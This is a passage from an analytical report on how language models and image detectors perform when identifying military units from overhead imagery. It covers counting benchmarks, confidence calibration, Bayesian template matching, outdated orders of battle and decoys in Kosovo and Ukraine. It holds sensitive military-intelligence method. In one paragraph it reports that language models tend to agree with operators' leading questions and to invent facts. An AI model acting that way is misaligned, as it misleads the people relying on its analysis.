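A model may also fill gaps with outdated unit structures from its training text. If an army has moved from ten tanks per company to fourteen, a model that still uses the old figure will count one company as a company and part of another. Retrieval should prevent this, but only if the search finds the new structure and the model uses it. A recent model showed outdated knowledge in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in August 2026. It described five as open although other people had already solved them.

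The operator's wording also affects the answer. A question such as "Is this the armoured battalion we were expecting?" encourages the model to say yes. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows that language models tend to agree with their users and to invent facts, but it does not yet have sufficient fixes. It is unknown how often the operator's wording changes which unit the model names.

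Even a neutral change of wording can change an answer, though how often depends very much on the model. Jia and colleagues told models to count from the top left or from the bottom right, which should make no difference. Beyond the variation between two identical runs, reversing the order changed the count in 51.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and in 0.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Counting and classifying in overhead images

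Some assistants may give the model the image itself instead of a list of detections. The largest public test on military sites is *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which has 10,738 overhead images of places such as airports, ports, barracks and launch sites. It tested 43 vision-language models. Most questions offer four options, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of all 43 |
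|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count objects | 59.3% | 36.9% | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Recognise the kind of site | 61.0% | 58.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Infer what the site is used for | 39.7% | 40.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Say what changed between images | 94.4% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| Answer misleading questions about absent facilities | 88.7% | 87.4% | 86.9% | 99.4% |

Inferring a site's use is the closest of these tasks to unit identification, because the model has to work out a purpose from a layout. Even the best model was wrong on this task a third of the time. GPT-5.4 did much worse than the older GPT-4o, which scored 63.8%, a result odd enough that the test should be repeated. The published average for each commercial model is identical to its score for estimating areas, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are best ignored. GPT-5.4 also drafted the annotations, and although people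 corrected them, some of its mistakes may remain in the answer key.

Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking may have scored 99.4% in the last row simply because it tends to answer no. It was right only 51.5% of the time when asked whether an object was present.

Newer models still miscount, as Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found in *From Seeing to Reporting*. They showed 50 computer-drawn scenes, each with 121 to 200 shapes, to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and asked each model to list every shape and give totals. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 scenes but gave wrong totals for 19 of them. In one scene, it correctly listed 173 shapes but gave totals that added up to 188. Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists and got the totals wrong every time.

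When a short program counted the entries in the same lists, the errors fell by 71% to 84%. This barely helped on aerial photographs from DOTA, a public collection with labelled aircraft, ships and vehicles. The lists for those photographs missed objects, and the program cannot count a tank that the model left off the list.

Models also struggle to count objects in ordinary photographs. In pictures with 8 to 80 objects, the best model Jia and colleagues tested gave the exact number 52% of the time, although it was right on every picture of up to 60 plain dots. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models have particular trouble when a picture contains several types of object, as a picture of a column of tanks, carriers and trucks would.

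### How well models state their own confidence

An operator who wants more than "likely" can ask the model for a percentage. Nobody seems to have tested such percentages on military units, but researchers have tested them on other questions:

| Questions | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of questions, 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| The hardest version of one set: guess a person's age at death to within a year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
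| 87 unsolved mathematical problems, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The first two rows come from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis to suit the results. They tested models including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all now old. The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, so their stated confidence varied less than their accuracy. If the same holds for identifying units, a stated 80% would be too low for a battalion parked in the open and too high for one mostly under trees.

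The third row is from Khaitan and colleagues and probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Its percentages still contained some information, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. An analyst could use percentages like these to rank identifications, but not to decide whether one is safe to act on. Even the ranking is uncertain, because it rests on only nine successes.

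Some models do much better on multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions, three times each. They scored them by the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

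These three studies do not include GPT-6.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those models may be better calibrated, but Flash-Lite's result is a reason to test their calibration before relying on it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that the stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

### Tests with military questions

Several recent tests use military material but measure skills other than identifying units. *SALUTE* (2026) tests knowledge of doctrine and defence news, such as why artillery can delay surveying its positions while GPS works. The model built for it beat the general models it came from on all eight tasks, but those general models have only 8 billion parameters. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests the decisions of nine models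 in 136 scenarios from wars since 1945.

The test closest to intelligence analysis, by a researcher named Keith, had ChatGPT and DeepSeek sort the political aims of historical wars into categories. They agreed with a human research team in 60% and 53% of cases respectively, according to a summary by Air University, the US Air Force's academic institution. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) is closer in subject. It pairs radar images with captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", but it covers only single vehicles and uses the same two nearly identical viewing angles as the standard MSTAR test.

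No accuracy figure for a language model that identifies enemy units appears to be public, either from a laboratory or from the field. Palantir's *AIP architecture* lists the logging of every action by users and AI agents among the platform's features. If analysts later established which units had been there, the armed forces could calculate the model's accuracy by comparing those units with the logged answers.

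### What the models do well, and how to build around it

The case for using a language model is still strong. A model can go through thousands of detections from several weeks, which no analyst has time to do, and the 94% for spotting changes between images suggests current models are good at part of that work. It can use a report that doesn't fit any template, such as a villager's account of fuel trucks turning back at a bridge. It can also point out conflicting evidence, for example that the order of battle put the suspected battalion 80 km away last night, or suggest a second explanation the operator hadn't thought of.

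How much of this an operator can rely on depends on the software around the model. The most useful measure is probably to take the matching away from the language model and give it to a tool. The model turns the question into a request, a program like Levitt's does the calculation, and the model explains the result. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, use this division of labour to analyse simulated battles, with separate tools to compute the metrics. With a third possibility added to the earlier choice between an armoured and a mechanised infantry battalion, the tool's output might look like this (the numbers are invented):

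| Candidate | Before the evidence | Relative fit of the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured battalion | 18% | 6 | 57% |
| Mechanised infantry battalion with tanks | 72% | 1 | 38% |
| Neither | 10% | 1 | 5% |

The tool calculates the last column by Bayes' rule. The operator can see the prior and the alternatives and object to either. The software should display this table directly, because a language model that miscounts its own list may also miscopy a percentage. Somebody still has to supply the priors and keep the templates up to date, which is work the language model seemed to save.

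The language model should receive the detector's score with every detection, so that it does not treat ten doubtful tanks as certain. If a dedicated detector is available, it should also do the counting. *GroundCount* (2026) reports that vision-language models counted correctly only 64% to 75% of the time, and recommends giving them a detector's output.

Each claim in the answer should link to the records it is based on, and a simple program can check that every vehicle mentioned appears in those records and that the totals agree. This makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Jia and colleagues found that making models tag each object rarely improved the count, but the tags left a record of which objects the models had missed or counted twice.

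Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model can help flag errors. When Shi and colleagues asked models to click on a named item on a computer screen, checking for disagreement with a cheaper model from another company flagged 61% of GPT-6.1's misses. Asking GPT-6.1 again flagged only 17%, though it also flagged fewer answers overall. The benefit would probably be smaller for unit identification, because both models would work from the same detections. If the detector has labelled fighting vehicles as tanks, the two may well agree on the wrong battalion.

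## How small errors and unusual forces produce a wrong unit

If a detector labels infantry fighting vehicles as tanks, the template program or language model that names the unit will be working from the wrong labels. Levitt points out that a program can also pick the wrong template when the images show large parts of a force, because forces do not always follow doctrine. An invented example shows how much the labels alone can matter.

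### Ten vehicles and two templates

Template A describes an armoured unit with 75% tanks and 25% fighting vehicles. Template B describes a mechanised infantry unit with the opposite mix. A detector labels ten vehicles in a field as seven tanks and three fighting vehicles.

If all ten labels are right, each tank is three times more probable from A than from B, and each fighting vehicle is three times more probable from B. The three fighting vehicles cancel out three of the tanks, so the likelihood ratio for A depends on the remaining four:

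3^7 × (1/3)^3 = 3^4 = 81

Now suppose the detector labels each type correctly 80% of the time. Some "tank" labels then come from fighting vehicles, and the chance that any one vehicle gets a "tank" label is:

from A: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

from B: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%

Each label now multiplies the ratio by 65/35, or about 1.86, instead of 3, so the ratio drops to 1.86^4, or about 12. If 60% of labels are correct, the two chances are 55% and 45%, and the ratio is (55/45)^4, or about 2.2. If both kinds of unit were equally common, the probability of A would be 99%, 92% and 69% for the three ratios. A program that treats every label as certain would report 99% each time.

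These figures assume that the detector confuses the two types equally often. A detector that recognises 95% of tanks but only 65% of fighting vehicles is still right 80% of the time on average over the two types, but it labels many fighting vehicles as tanks. The chance of a "tank" label is then 80% from A and 50% from B, and the same ten labels give a ratio of only 1.7. If the detector recognises 65% of tanks and 95% of fighting vehicles instead, the ratio is 149. That is higher than with perfect labels, because this detector often misses tanks and rarely labels a fighting vehicle as one, so seven "tank" labels probably mean more than seven tanks. An engineer therefore needs the detector's confusion matrix for this calculation, not just its average accuracy.

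The calculation also treats the ten vehicles as a random sample of the unit, but vehicles in one field usually come from the same company. If a mechanised infantry unit has a tank company attached, the field may contain only tanks. Ten correctly labelled tanks would then give a ratio of 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of the wrong unit.

### When the errors are shared

Multiplying the probabilities that each label is correct assumes that the errors are independent. But all ten vehicles are in the same snow, and the sensor images them from the same angle. A new scene, which greatly reduced accuracy in Shaya's tests, affects every vehicle in the picture.

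A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent vehicles a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the labels are either all right or all wrong. With a correlation of 1/6, ten vehicles provide as much evidence as four with unrelated errors (10 ÷ 2.5). The labels are still split 70 to 30, so the lead of four tanks shrinks to 1.6. For the detector with 80% correct labels, the ratio drops from 12 to 1.86^1.6, or about 2.7.

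With a correlation of 1/6, even a hundred vehicles provide less evidence than six independent ones. An analyst therefore gains very little from finding more vehicles in the same picture. But ten other vehicles from the same unit, seen in different weather and with the same result, would raise the ratio from 2.7 to about 7.

The same chances show how often a program would call a mechanised unit armoured, if it always picks the template that fits better and settles ties at random:

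| Labels | Ratio for A from 7 "tanks" and 3 "fighting vehicles" | Mechanised units called armoured |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 81 | 5% |
| 80% correct, separate errors | 12 | 17% |
| 80% correct, shared errors (worth four vehicles) | 2.7 | 28% |
| 60% correct, separate errors | 2.2 | 38% |

A retrained copy of the network would probably make many of the same mistakes as the original. When Shaya left some vehicle types out of the reference images at the test angle, the results varied little between training runs but a lot depending on which types were missing. With a gap of 30 degrees, accuracy on the missing types ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%.

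### Why a count does not give the echelon

A tank battalion on the Soviet pattern has 31 tanks. A detector with 60% recall finds 18.6 of them on average. With 90% recall, it finds an average of 18 tanks in two companies of ten tanks each. The probability of exactly 18 detections is 14% for the battalion and 29% for the two companies, so that count is only about twice as likely to come from the two companies as from the battalion.

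An analyst who knows the recall can estimate how many tanks are present by dividing the number of detections by it. Eighteen detections suggest 20 tanks at 90% recall, 30 tanks at 60%, and 60 tanks, or two battalions, if snow has cut recall to 30%. An analyst can't infer the echelon from the count without knowing the recall.

Even a correct count of tanks may not identify the unit, because twenty tanks could also be a battalion of 31 that has lost eleven. Battle Order's *Soviet Tank Company (1980s)* explains that the Soviet army also had different kinds of tank company for tank regiments and motor rifle regiments. Those in motor rifle regiments commonly had 13 tanks, which made a battalion of 40.

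False alarms push the count the other way, and decoys add to them. The corrected estimate is:

number of tanks = detections × precision ÷ recall

If a detector has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, 18 detections suggest 22 or 23 tanks. The false detections and missed tanks partly cancel out, but an analyst who corrected only for the missed tanks would report 30.

Repeated passes can also cause tanks to be counted twice. Suppose the sensor passes over the battalion twice and finds 60% of the tanks each time, and the misses on the two passes are unrelated. It makes about 37 detections of 26 different tanks, because it detects 11 of them twice. Software that recognises none of the repeats reports 37 tanks, which is more than the battalion has. Software that recognises about half of them reports 32, which is nearly right only because the remaining double counts roughly offset the missed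 tanks.

The overlap between passes can be useful if the software matches the repeats correctly. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking a catch and counting the marked fish in the next one:

number of tanks = found on pass 1 × found on pass 2 ÷ found on both

For the battalion, this gives 18.6 × 18.6 ÷ 11.2, or 31. For the two companies, it gives 18 × 18 ÷ 16.2, or 20. But if 11 of the battalion's tanks are under trees on both passes, and the detector finds 90% of the other 20, the formula also gives 20, and the battalion looks exactly like two companies. As with the multiplied labels, the method fails because the misses have a common cause.

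Cantwell and colleagues' program looked for the smallest number of vehicles that could plausibly have caused the sightings. It counted too few blue vehicles because that number was lower than the number in view. The eight red vehicles in view could have caused all the red sightings, but that grouping was too close to a conflict, so the program added a ninth and counted too many.

### Right name, wrong contents

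A program can also name a unit correctly but mislead the operator about its strength. The Russian battalion tactical group was a temporary force of infantry, tanks, artillery and support built around one battalion. Russian officials gave its size as 700 to 900 people. *Not Built for Purpose* (Kofman and Lee, 2022) concluded from captured documents and leaked personnel lists that the groups sent into Ukraine may have had anywhere from 350 to 900.

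One reason was that Russia had apparently reduced the official strength of its motor rifle (mechanised infantry) units:

| Motor rifle unit | Earlier strength on paper | Reduced strength on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 461 or 539 | about 345 |
| Company | 101 or 113 | 75 or 76 |
| Platoon | 30 or 32 | 22 |

Many battalions had only 230 to 280 soldiers present but still brought many of their armoured vehicles. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, and some carried nobody else. Software that counts vehicles from above could therefore have matched such a battalion to the right template even though about half the expected soldiers were missing. The missing soldiers were mostly infantry, who clear buildings, hold ground and protect the tanks.

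The error grows when a staff adds up units. American officials counted 125 to 130 battalion tactical groups in the invasion force. At 700 to 900 people each, 125 groups would have totaled 87,500 to 112,500 people. Kofman and Lee put the actual figure at about 80,000, excluding auxiliaries and other supporting elements. They also found that some units fought as whole regiments, and that the regiment sometimes kept control of the artillery. A program that assigned those guns to the nearest battalion would have made that battalion look stronger than it was.

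### Mixed, improvised and dispersed forces

Armies also mix their units on purpose. American brigade commanders routinely swap companies between tank and mechanised infantry battalions to suit a task. Suppose a tank battalion with 31 tanks swaps two companies of ten tanks each for two companies of ten fighting vehicles each. It now has 11 tanks and 20 fighting vehicles, so template B fits it better, although its headquarters, radio net and probably its supply vehicles are still those of a tank battalion.

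An analyst who knows a foreign army's habits can write templates for its usual mixtures, but improvised groups are harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how, in the second year of the war, Russian commanders restructured their forces and developed specialised assault detachments. After the battle for Bakhmut, which the Wagner mercenary group had mostly fought, the army adopted assault groupings and expendable formations of convicts more widely. A template library from 2021 would not have included these formations.

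Drones have since broken up the formations that template programs look for. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, explains that the number of sensors makes it difficult to move a combat grouping into position unseen. By May 2026, neither side could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front on the scale needed for an operational breakthrough, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Since 2025, Russia has attacked mainly by infiltration, usually with groups of one to three infantrymen who try to slip past Ukrainian positions and gather behind them.

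The tanks in Cantwell and colleagues' model platoon drive 50 to 200 m apart, well within their program's 1,000 m limit for grouping. If crews hide their tanks 2 km apart, the program groups none of them, even with a perfect detector. Raising the limit to 3 km would let it group them, but the search circle around each tank would cover nine times the area and include many more vehicles from other units. In parts of the front where Russian and Ukrainian positions are intermixed, some of those vehicles would belong to the other side.

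Improvised groups also change from day to day. *Russia is storming positions in Pokrovsk direction with small groups* quotes a Ukrainian brigade spokeswoman who said that Russian troops attacked in armoured vehicles one day and on foot or motorcycles on others. She called their actions "always different". This is one brigade's account of its enemy, but it fits the institutes' broader account.

The old templates still have some use, however. Russia has still made occasional mechanised attacks of platoon to battalion size, and Ukraine has returned to limited ones. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached places 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions. A system that had discarded its mechanised templates after two years of infantry attacks would have been badly prepared for this.

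### Motorcycles, cars and tanks in containers

Some Russian attacks use vehicles that a military image library may not contain. In one attack, which a Ukrainian brigade described in *Russia is storming Kramatorsk sector with motorcycles and armoured vehicles*, ten motorcycles advanced with three to five armoured vehicles. A detector trained on armour would find at most the armoured vehicles, missing at least two thirds of the vehicles in the attack. A program could then reasonably match the vehicles it found to a mechanised platoon.

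Motorcycles are hard to spot even for a detector that has a category for them. By the rule of thumb for human observers, a person needs pixels no larger than 40 cm to detect a motorcycle 80 cm wide, and pixels of about 10 cm to tell what class of vehicle it is. A drone can provide images that sharp, but most satellites cannot.

Russia continues to use motorcycles in assaults. A Ukrainian military observer cited in 24 Kanal's *Россия меняет подход к ведению боевых действий в условиях позиционной войны* said that Russia planned to give its assault units more than 2,600 buggies, motorcycles and quad bikes from reserves in 2026, and about 4,200 more from industry in the first quarter. Grey Dynamics' *Russian Motorcycle Platoons* attributes the shift to motorcycles mainly to heavy losses of armoured vehicles, and gives the 39th Motor Rifle Brigade as an example of a unit that broke through using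 motorcycles. In November 2026, a Ukrainian brigade near Pokrovsk was still reporting attacks with armoured vehicles and motorcycles, as well as small groups of infantry moving under cover of fog, according to UA.NEWS's *Fighters from the Rubizh Brigade repelled an enemy assault*.

Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that Russia still had many thousands of armoured vehicles, including tanks, in January 2026 but did not use them often or in large numbers, because mines, drones and artillery destroy them easily. Tanks parked behind the front are therefore weak evidence about the next attack, and an attack may come even when no tanks are present.

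Russian regiments have also attacked in ordinary compact cars, according to Trench Art's *How to Fight a War from a Crappy Compact Car*. Software that discards civilian cars will miss these attackers, but keeping them fills the operator's map with cars that may belong to people who live there. A more accurate image classifier cannot solve this problem, because the label "civilian car" is already correct.

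Crews also change the look of vehicles that the library does contain. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, published a picture of two tanks with shipping containers as armour. Seen from above, a tank inside a container may look more like a lorry. A BMP-1, an old infantry fighting vehicle, appeared near Chasiv Yar covered in steel bristles to protect it from drones. An analyst at RUSI said that nobody had seen such protection in the war before, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops launch motorcycle raids targeting Ukrainian drone units in new tactics* (2025). Bristles would probably change a vehicle's radar image as well as its outline, though no published test shows by how much.

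### Why the nearest template can win by a wide margin

A program with only two templates finds which one fits better but does not test whether either fits well. Suppose it receives 40 correctly labelled vehicles, 22 tanks and 18 fighting vehicles. Tanks again outnumber fighting vehicles by four, so the ratio for A is again 81. But among 40 vehicles, an armoured unit (A) should have about 30 tanks and a mechanised unit (B) about 10, so this group fits both templates poorly.

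To expose the problem, an engineer can add an unlisted unit whose share of tanks could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every share equally likely. The chance that such a unit produces a particular sequence of x tanks and y fighting vehicles is:

x! × y! ÷ (x + y + 1)!

(The exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3.) The evidence from the forty vehicles is about eight times more probable if they belong to the unlisted unit than if they belong to A. The program's ratio of 81 to 1 for A over B was correct, but A was probably the wrong unit.

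For the original ten vehicles, again with perfect labels, the chance of the observed sequence is about 1 in 480 from A, 1 in 38,800 from B and 1 in 1,320 from the unlisted unit. The sequence is therefore 81 times as likely from A as from B, but less than 3 times as likely from A as from the unlisted unit. Ten vehicles are too few to show that A is a good match.

Cantwell and colleagues considered adding an unknown type of unit but were sceptical. They argued that, without a deeper analysis of how probable such a unit is, the method has a firm theoretical basis but rests on more or less arbitrary assumptions. Treating every share as equally likely is indeed arbitrary. But leaving out the unknown type assumes that its probability is zero, which is a much worse assumption for the war in Ukraine.

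### What a "none of these" answer does and costs

An open-set classifier can reject every category on its list. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), it must classify members of the known categories correctly and also detect and reject everything else. These tasks conflict, because a stricter limit for accepting a match rejects more unfamiliar objects but also more genuine members of the known categories. Unfamiliar objects are also far more varied than the known categories, so no training set can cover them all.

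A simple rule comes from *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which recognises drones by their radio signals. The program turns each signal into a point in a space of features and measures how far it is from the centre of each known type, allowing for how widely that type normally varies. It picks the nearest type but accepts it only within this limit:

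limit = average distance of known examples + 3 × their standard deviation

In an invented example, known tank battalions are 2.0 from their centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the rule sets the limit at 3.5. It would label a new group at 3.1 a tank battalion and a group at 4.2 unknown, even if "tank battalion" is the nearest type. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the rule rejects only about one genuine tank battalion in 740.

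They may not follow one in wartime. If the examples came from exercises with full battalions, a battalion that has lost a third of its tanks could be at 4.2, and the program would reject it. Adding damaged battalions to the examples might raise the average to 3.0 and the standard deviation to 1.0. The limit would then rise to 6.0, and many improvised groups would pass as tank battalions.

Here is what the option might do for 100 groups of vehicles, of which 70 belong to listed types of unit and 30 do not (also invented):

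| | Must name a unit | May answer "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| Listed type, named correctly | 63 | 56 |
| Listed type, named wrongly | 7 | 4 |
| Listed type, rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Unlisted type, named wrongly | 30 | 6 |
| Unlisted type, rejected | 0 | 24 |
| Share of the names that are right | 63% | 85% |

But an analyst then has to examine 34 groups, including seven that the program would have named correctly. The gain also depends on how unusual the enemy is. If only 30 of the 100 groups belonged to listed types, about 60% of the names the same program gave would be correct, compared with 27% if it had to name every group.

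A fair test has to count both correct and incorrect rejections, as *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) does for vehicles in the MSTAR radar images. The paper also reports the test's openness, a number that is 0 when every type in the test was in the training set and approaches 1 as unknown types increasingly outnumber known ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for military units.

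A result of "none of these" can still be useful. The drone classifier puts rejected signals in a pool and looks for clusters among them. A program for units could do the same, and if groups of ten motorcycles and a few armoured vehicles kept appearing in the pool, analysts could write a template for them. In the meantime, the operator could still read "about 20 armoured vehicles, mostly tanks, no known type of unit", which is less specific than "armoured battalion" but may be all the evidence supports. When two templates fit about equally well, the program can name both, an option Cantwell and colleagues included in theirs.

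### A correct match to an outdated template

A program can perform every step correctly and still give a wrong answer if its template or order of battle is out of date. For example, a program using a template from before Russia's reductions could correctly identify a motor rifle battalion but report that it has 539 people, whereas the newer template gives about 345. Better imagery of the vehicles would not reveal the mistake, because the detections would still match the old template.

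Official references can lag for good reasons. The U.S. Army's *Russian Tactics* (2024), a manual for training and professional education, explains how Russia would fight according to its doctrine and warns that it does not represent how Russia is fighting in Ukraine. The war may affect its diagrams of units, and the Army considers it too early to assess how any Russian unit will be structured and equipped over the next five to ten years. These warnings are in the introduction, so they are lost if an engineer copies only the diagrams into a template library.

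Changes above the battalion also cause errors. Ukraine began moving to a system of corps in early 2025. A Russian program that still used the old hierarchy could identify every Ukrainian brigade correctly and still group them into the wrong larger formation. Locations go out of date faster than structures. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia probably moved elite airborne and naval infantry units from the Pokrovsk area to the southern front in 2026. If the order of battle still placed them near Pokrovsk, a program could give their names to any units that had replaced them.

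Such an error can also sustain itself. If the software saves its identification in the order of battle, the next match will start from a record that seems to confirm the identification but contains no new observation. Storing the source and date of every entry would let the software exclude its own earlier guesses. If templates were dated too, the software could run the match with both the old and new versions and show the operator where the results differ.

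## Decoys, camouflage and false signals

An enemy can cause most of these errors on purpose. A net over a tank makes the detector more likely to miss it, as snow does, and a dummy tank adds a false detection, as a rock or a shed might. Accidental errors sometimes offset each other, as missed tanks and false alarms do in a count, but an enemy can plan the errors so that they all suggest the same wrong unit.

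A decoy is an object or signal that someone has made to pass for real equipment. Decoys are one of several kinds of deception, and each kind attacks a different step between the sensor and the suggestion:

| Deception | Effect on the inference | What the sensor records | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding vehicles under nets, trees or roofs | Lower recall, so the unit looks smaller or absent | Empty ground, or a barn | Tracks leading in, heat, radio signals |
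| Changing a vehicle's apparent type | A wrong label | A vehicle of another type, or none | Another angle, another kind of sensor, a person looking at the picture |
| Adding false vehicles | Lower precision | The right outline, sometimes with the right heat | No ruts, no movement, a sharper image |
| Imitating a unit's layout or radio traffic | A match with the wrong template | A typical formation or a busy radio net | No supply traffic, or sources outside the enemy's control |
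| Altering images or records | Wrong input to any step | The truth, until someone changes it | The original file, or another supplier's image |

A deception that works against one sensor may fail against another. Russian forces have painted aircraft on runways to make air bases look active, according to Adevărul's *Cele mai nebunești arme din arsenalul de diversiune al armatei lui Putin*. In a photograph from straight above, a good painting may pass for a bomber. But paint has no height, so it casts no shadow, and a radar image shows flat concrete. Radar is no better than a camera at detecting a tank inside a metal barn. Ruts leading to the door are more useful evidence than either sensor's image of the barn itself.

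### Why a faithful copy defeats the match

Suppose the enemy sets out 31 inflatable tanks in company columns, with dummy fuel trucks and a dummy command post at the usual distances. If the copy is faithful, the sensor records the same pattern as it would from a real battalion:

likelihood ratio = probability of the pattern from a real battalion ÷ probability of the pattern from decoys = 1

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a real battalion against decoys are then the same after the match as before it.

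A good match is still useful, because it rules out other explanations, such as a supply column. Suppose that the chances beforehand are 10% for a real battalion, 5% for decoys and 85% for something else. (These figures are invented, as are the other probabilities in this example.) Here is the probability of a real battalion according to a program that ignores decoys and one that considers them:

| How much more probable the pattern is from a battalion, real or dummy, than from something else | Decoys ignored | Decoys considered |
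|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 54% | 43% |
| 100 times | 92% | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 66% |

The probability in the last column can never exceed 67%, because a real battalion was twice as probable as decoys before the match, and no match changes that ratio. Once a match is good enough to rule out the other explanations, a better match raises the first program's score without making the unit any more likely to be real.

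A match can even be suspiciously good. Esch reported that real units in Europe often did not keep to the classical formations. If real battalions kept to the textbook layout 10% of the time and decoy crews 40% of the time, a textbook layout would have a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The odds of a real battalion against decoys would fall from 2 to 1 to 1 to 2. (A decoy crew that knew this would park its tanks untidily.)

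To tell a real unit from a group of decoys, an analyst needs evidence that the decoys do not imitate. If a tank has just been driven, it has left ruts and its engine is still warm. A battalion needs fuel and food, so trucks come and go, and its staff will eventually use a radio.

Finding such evidence often counts for much more than failing to find it. Suppose a drone watching for an hour would see a vehicle drive off from 10% of real battalions and from 0.5% of decoy groups, which may include a few real vehicles. If the drone sees movement, the ratio is 20, and the odds that the battalion is real rise from 2 to 1 to 40 to 1. If it sees none, the ratio is 0.9, and the odds fall only to about 1.8 to 1. A real battalion in reserve may stand still for days with cold engines and silent radios, which makes it look much like a set of decoys.

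### Kosovo, 1999

Investigators had a rare chance to compare claims with wrecks after NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed around 120 tanks, about 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*. In July, a team of 35 experts visited 429 locations. The Independent gave the results for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

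| Result | Strikes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck confirmed on site | 26 | 14% |
| No wreck, but several sources supported the claim | 67 | 37% |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 | 10% |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33% |
| Decoy | 9 | 5% |

NATO counted the 93 strikes in the top two rows as successful, according to Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. For armoured personnel carriers, it counted 153 successful strikes but found only 12 wrecks.

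These figures only weakly support Kosovo's reputation as a triumph for decoys. Duplicate reports were twice as common as confirmed decoys. Nobody knows how many of the 60 unconfirmed strikes hit decoys, but if all of them did, the decoy share would be 38% instead of 5%. One of the pilots, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalled that the number of decoys grew as the war went on. The published figures do not show how often decoys fooled pilots, because they leave out the decoys that pilots recognised and ignored.

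Most of the later argument was about claimed strikes for which no wreck was found. In May 2000, Newsweek obtained an internal US Air Force document that listed 14 tanks, 18 armoured personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces as verifiably destroyed. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the document logged only 58 accurate strikes, while NATO had "confirmed" 744. The figure of 14 tanks matches NATO's own count of tank wrecks in Hansard, so the two sides disagreed less about the wrecks on the ground than about what had been there earlier.

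General John Corley, who led the assessment, said that clearing damaged equipment off the battlefield is basic military doctrine. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the document as a working draft, not a suppressed report. A critic claimed in a reply to the magazine that Corley's team had made a case for only 77 strikes on tanks, and that it reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes it had first logged as multiple hits.

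Even experts on the ground soon after the war could not resolve a third of the reported strikes. An army that wanted to measure how often its software identified whole units correctly would have the same problem, and most of the units would have moved away before anyone could check them.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys, but the published numbers are less reliable than those from Kosovo. taz's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* reports that Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, but does not say who counted the missiles. Ukraine also uses full-size inflatables, some from the Czech firm Inflatech, which sells some models with heat sources.

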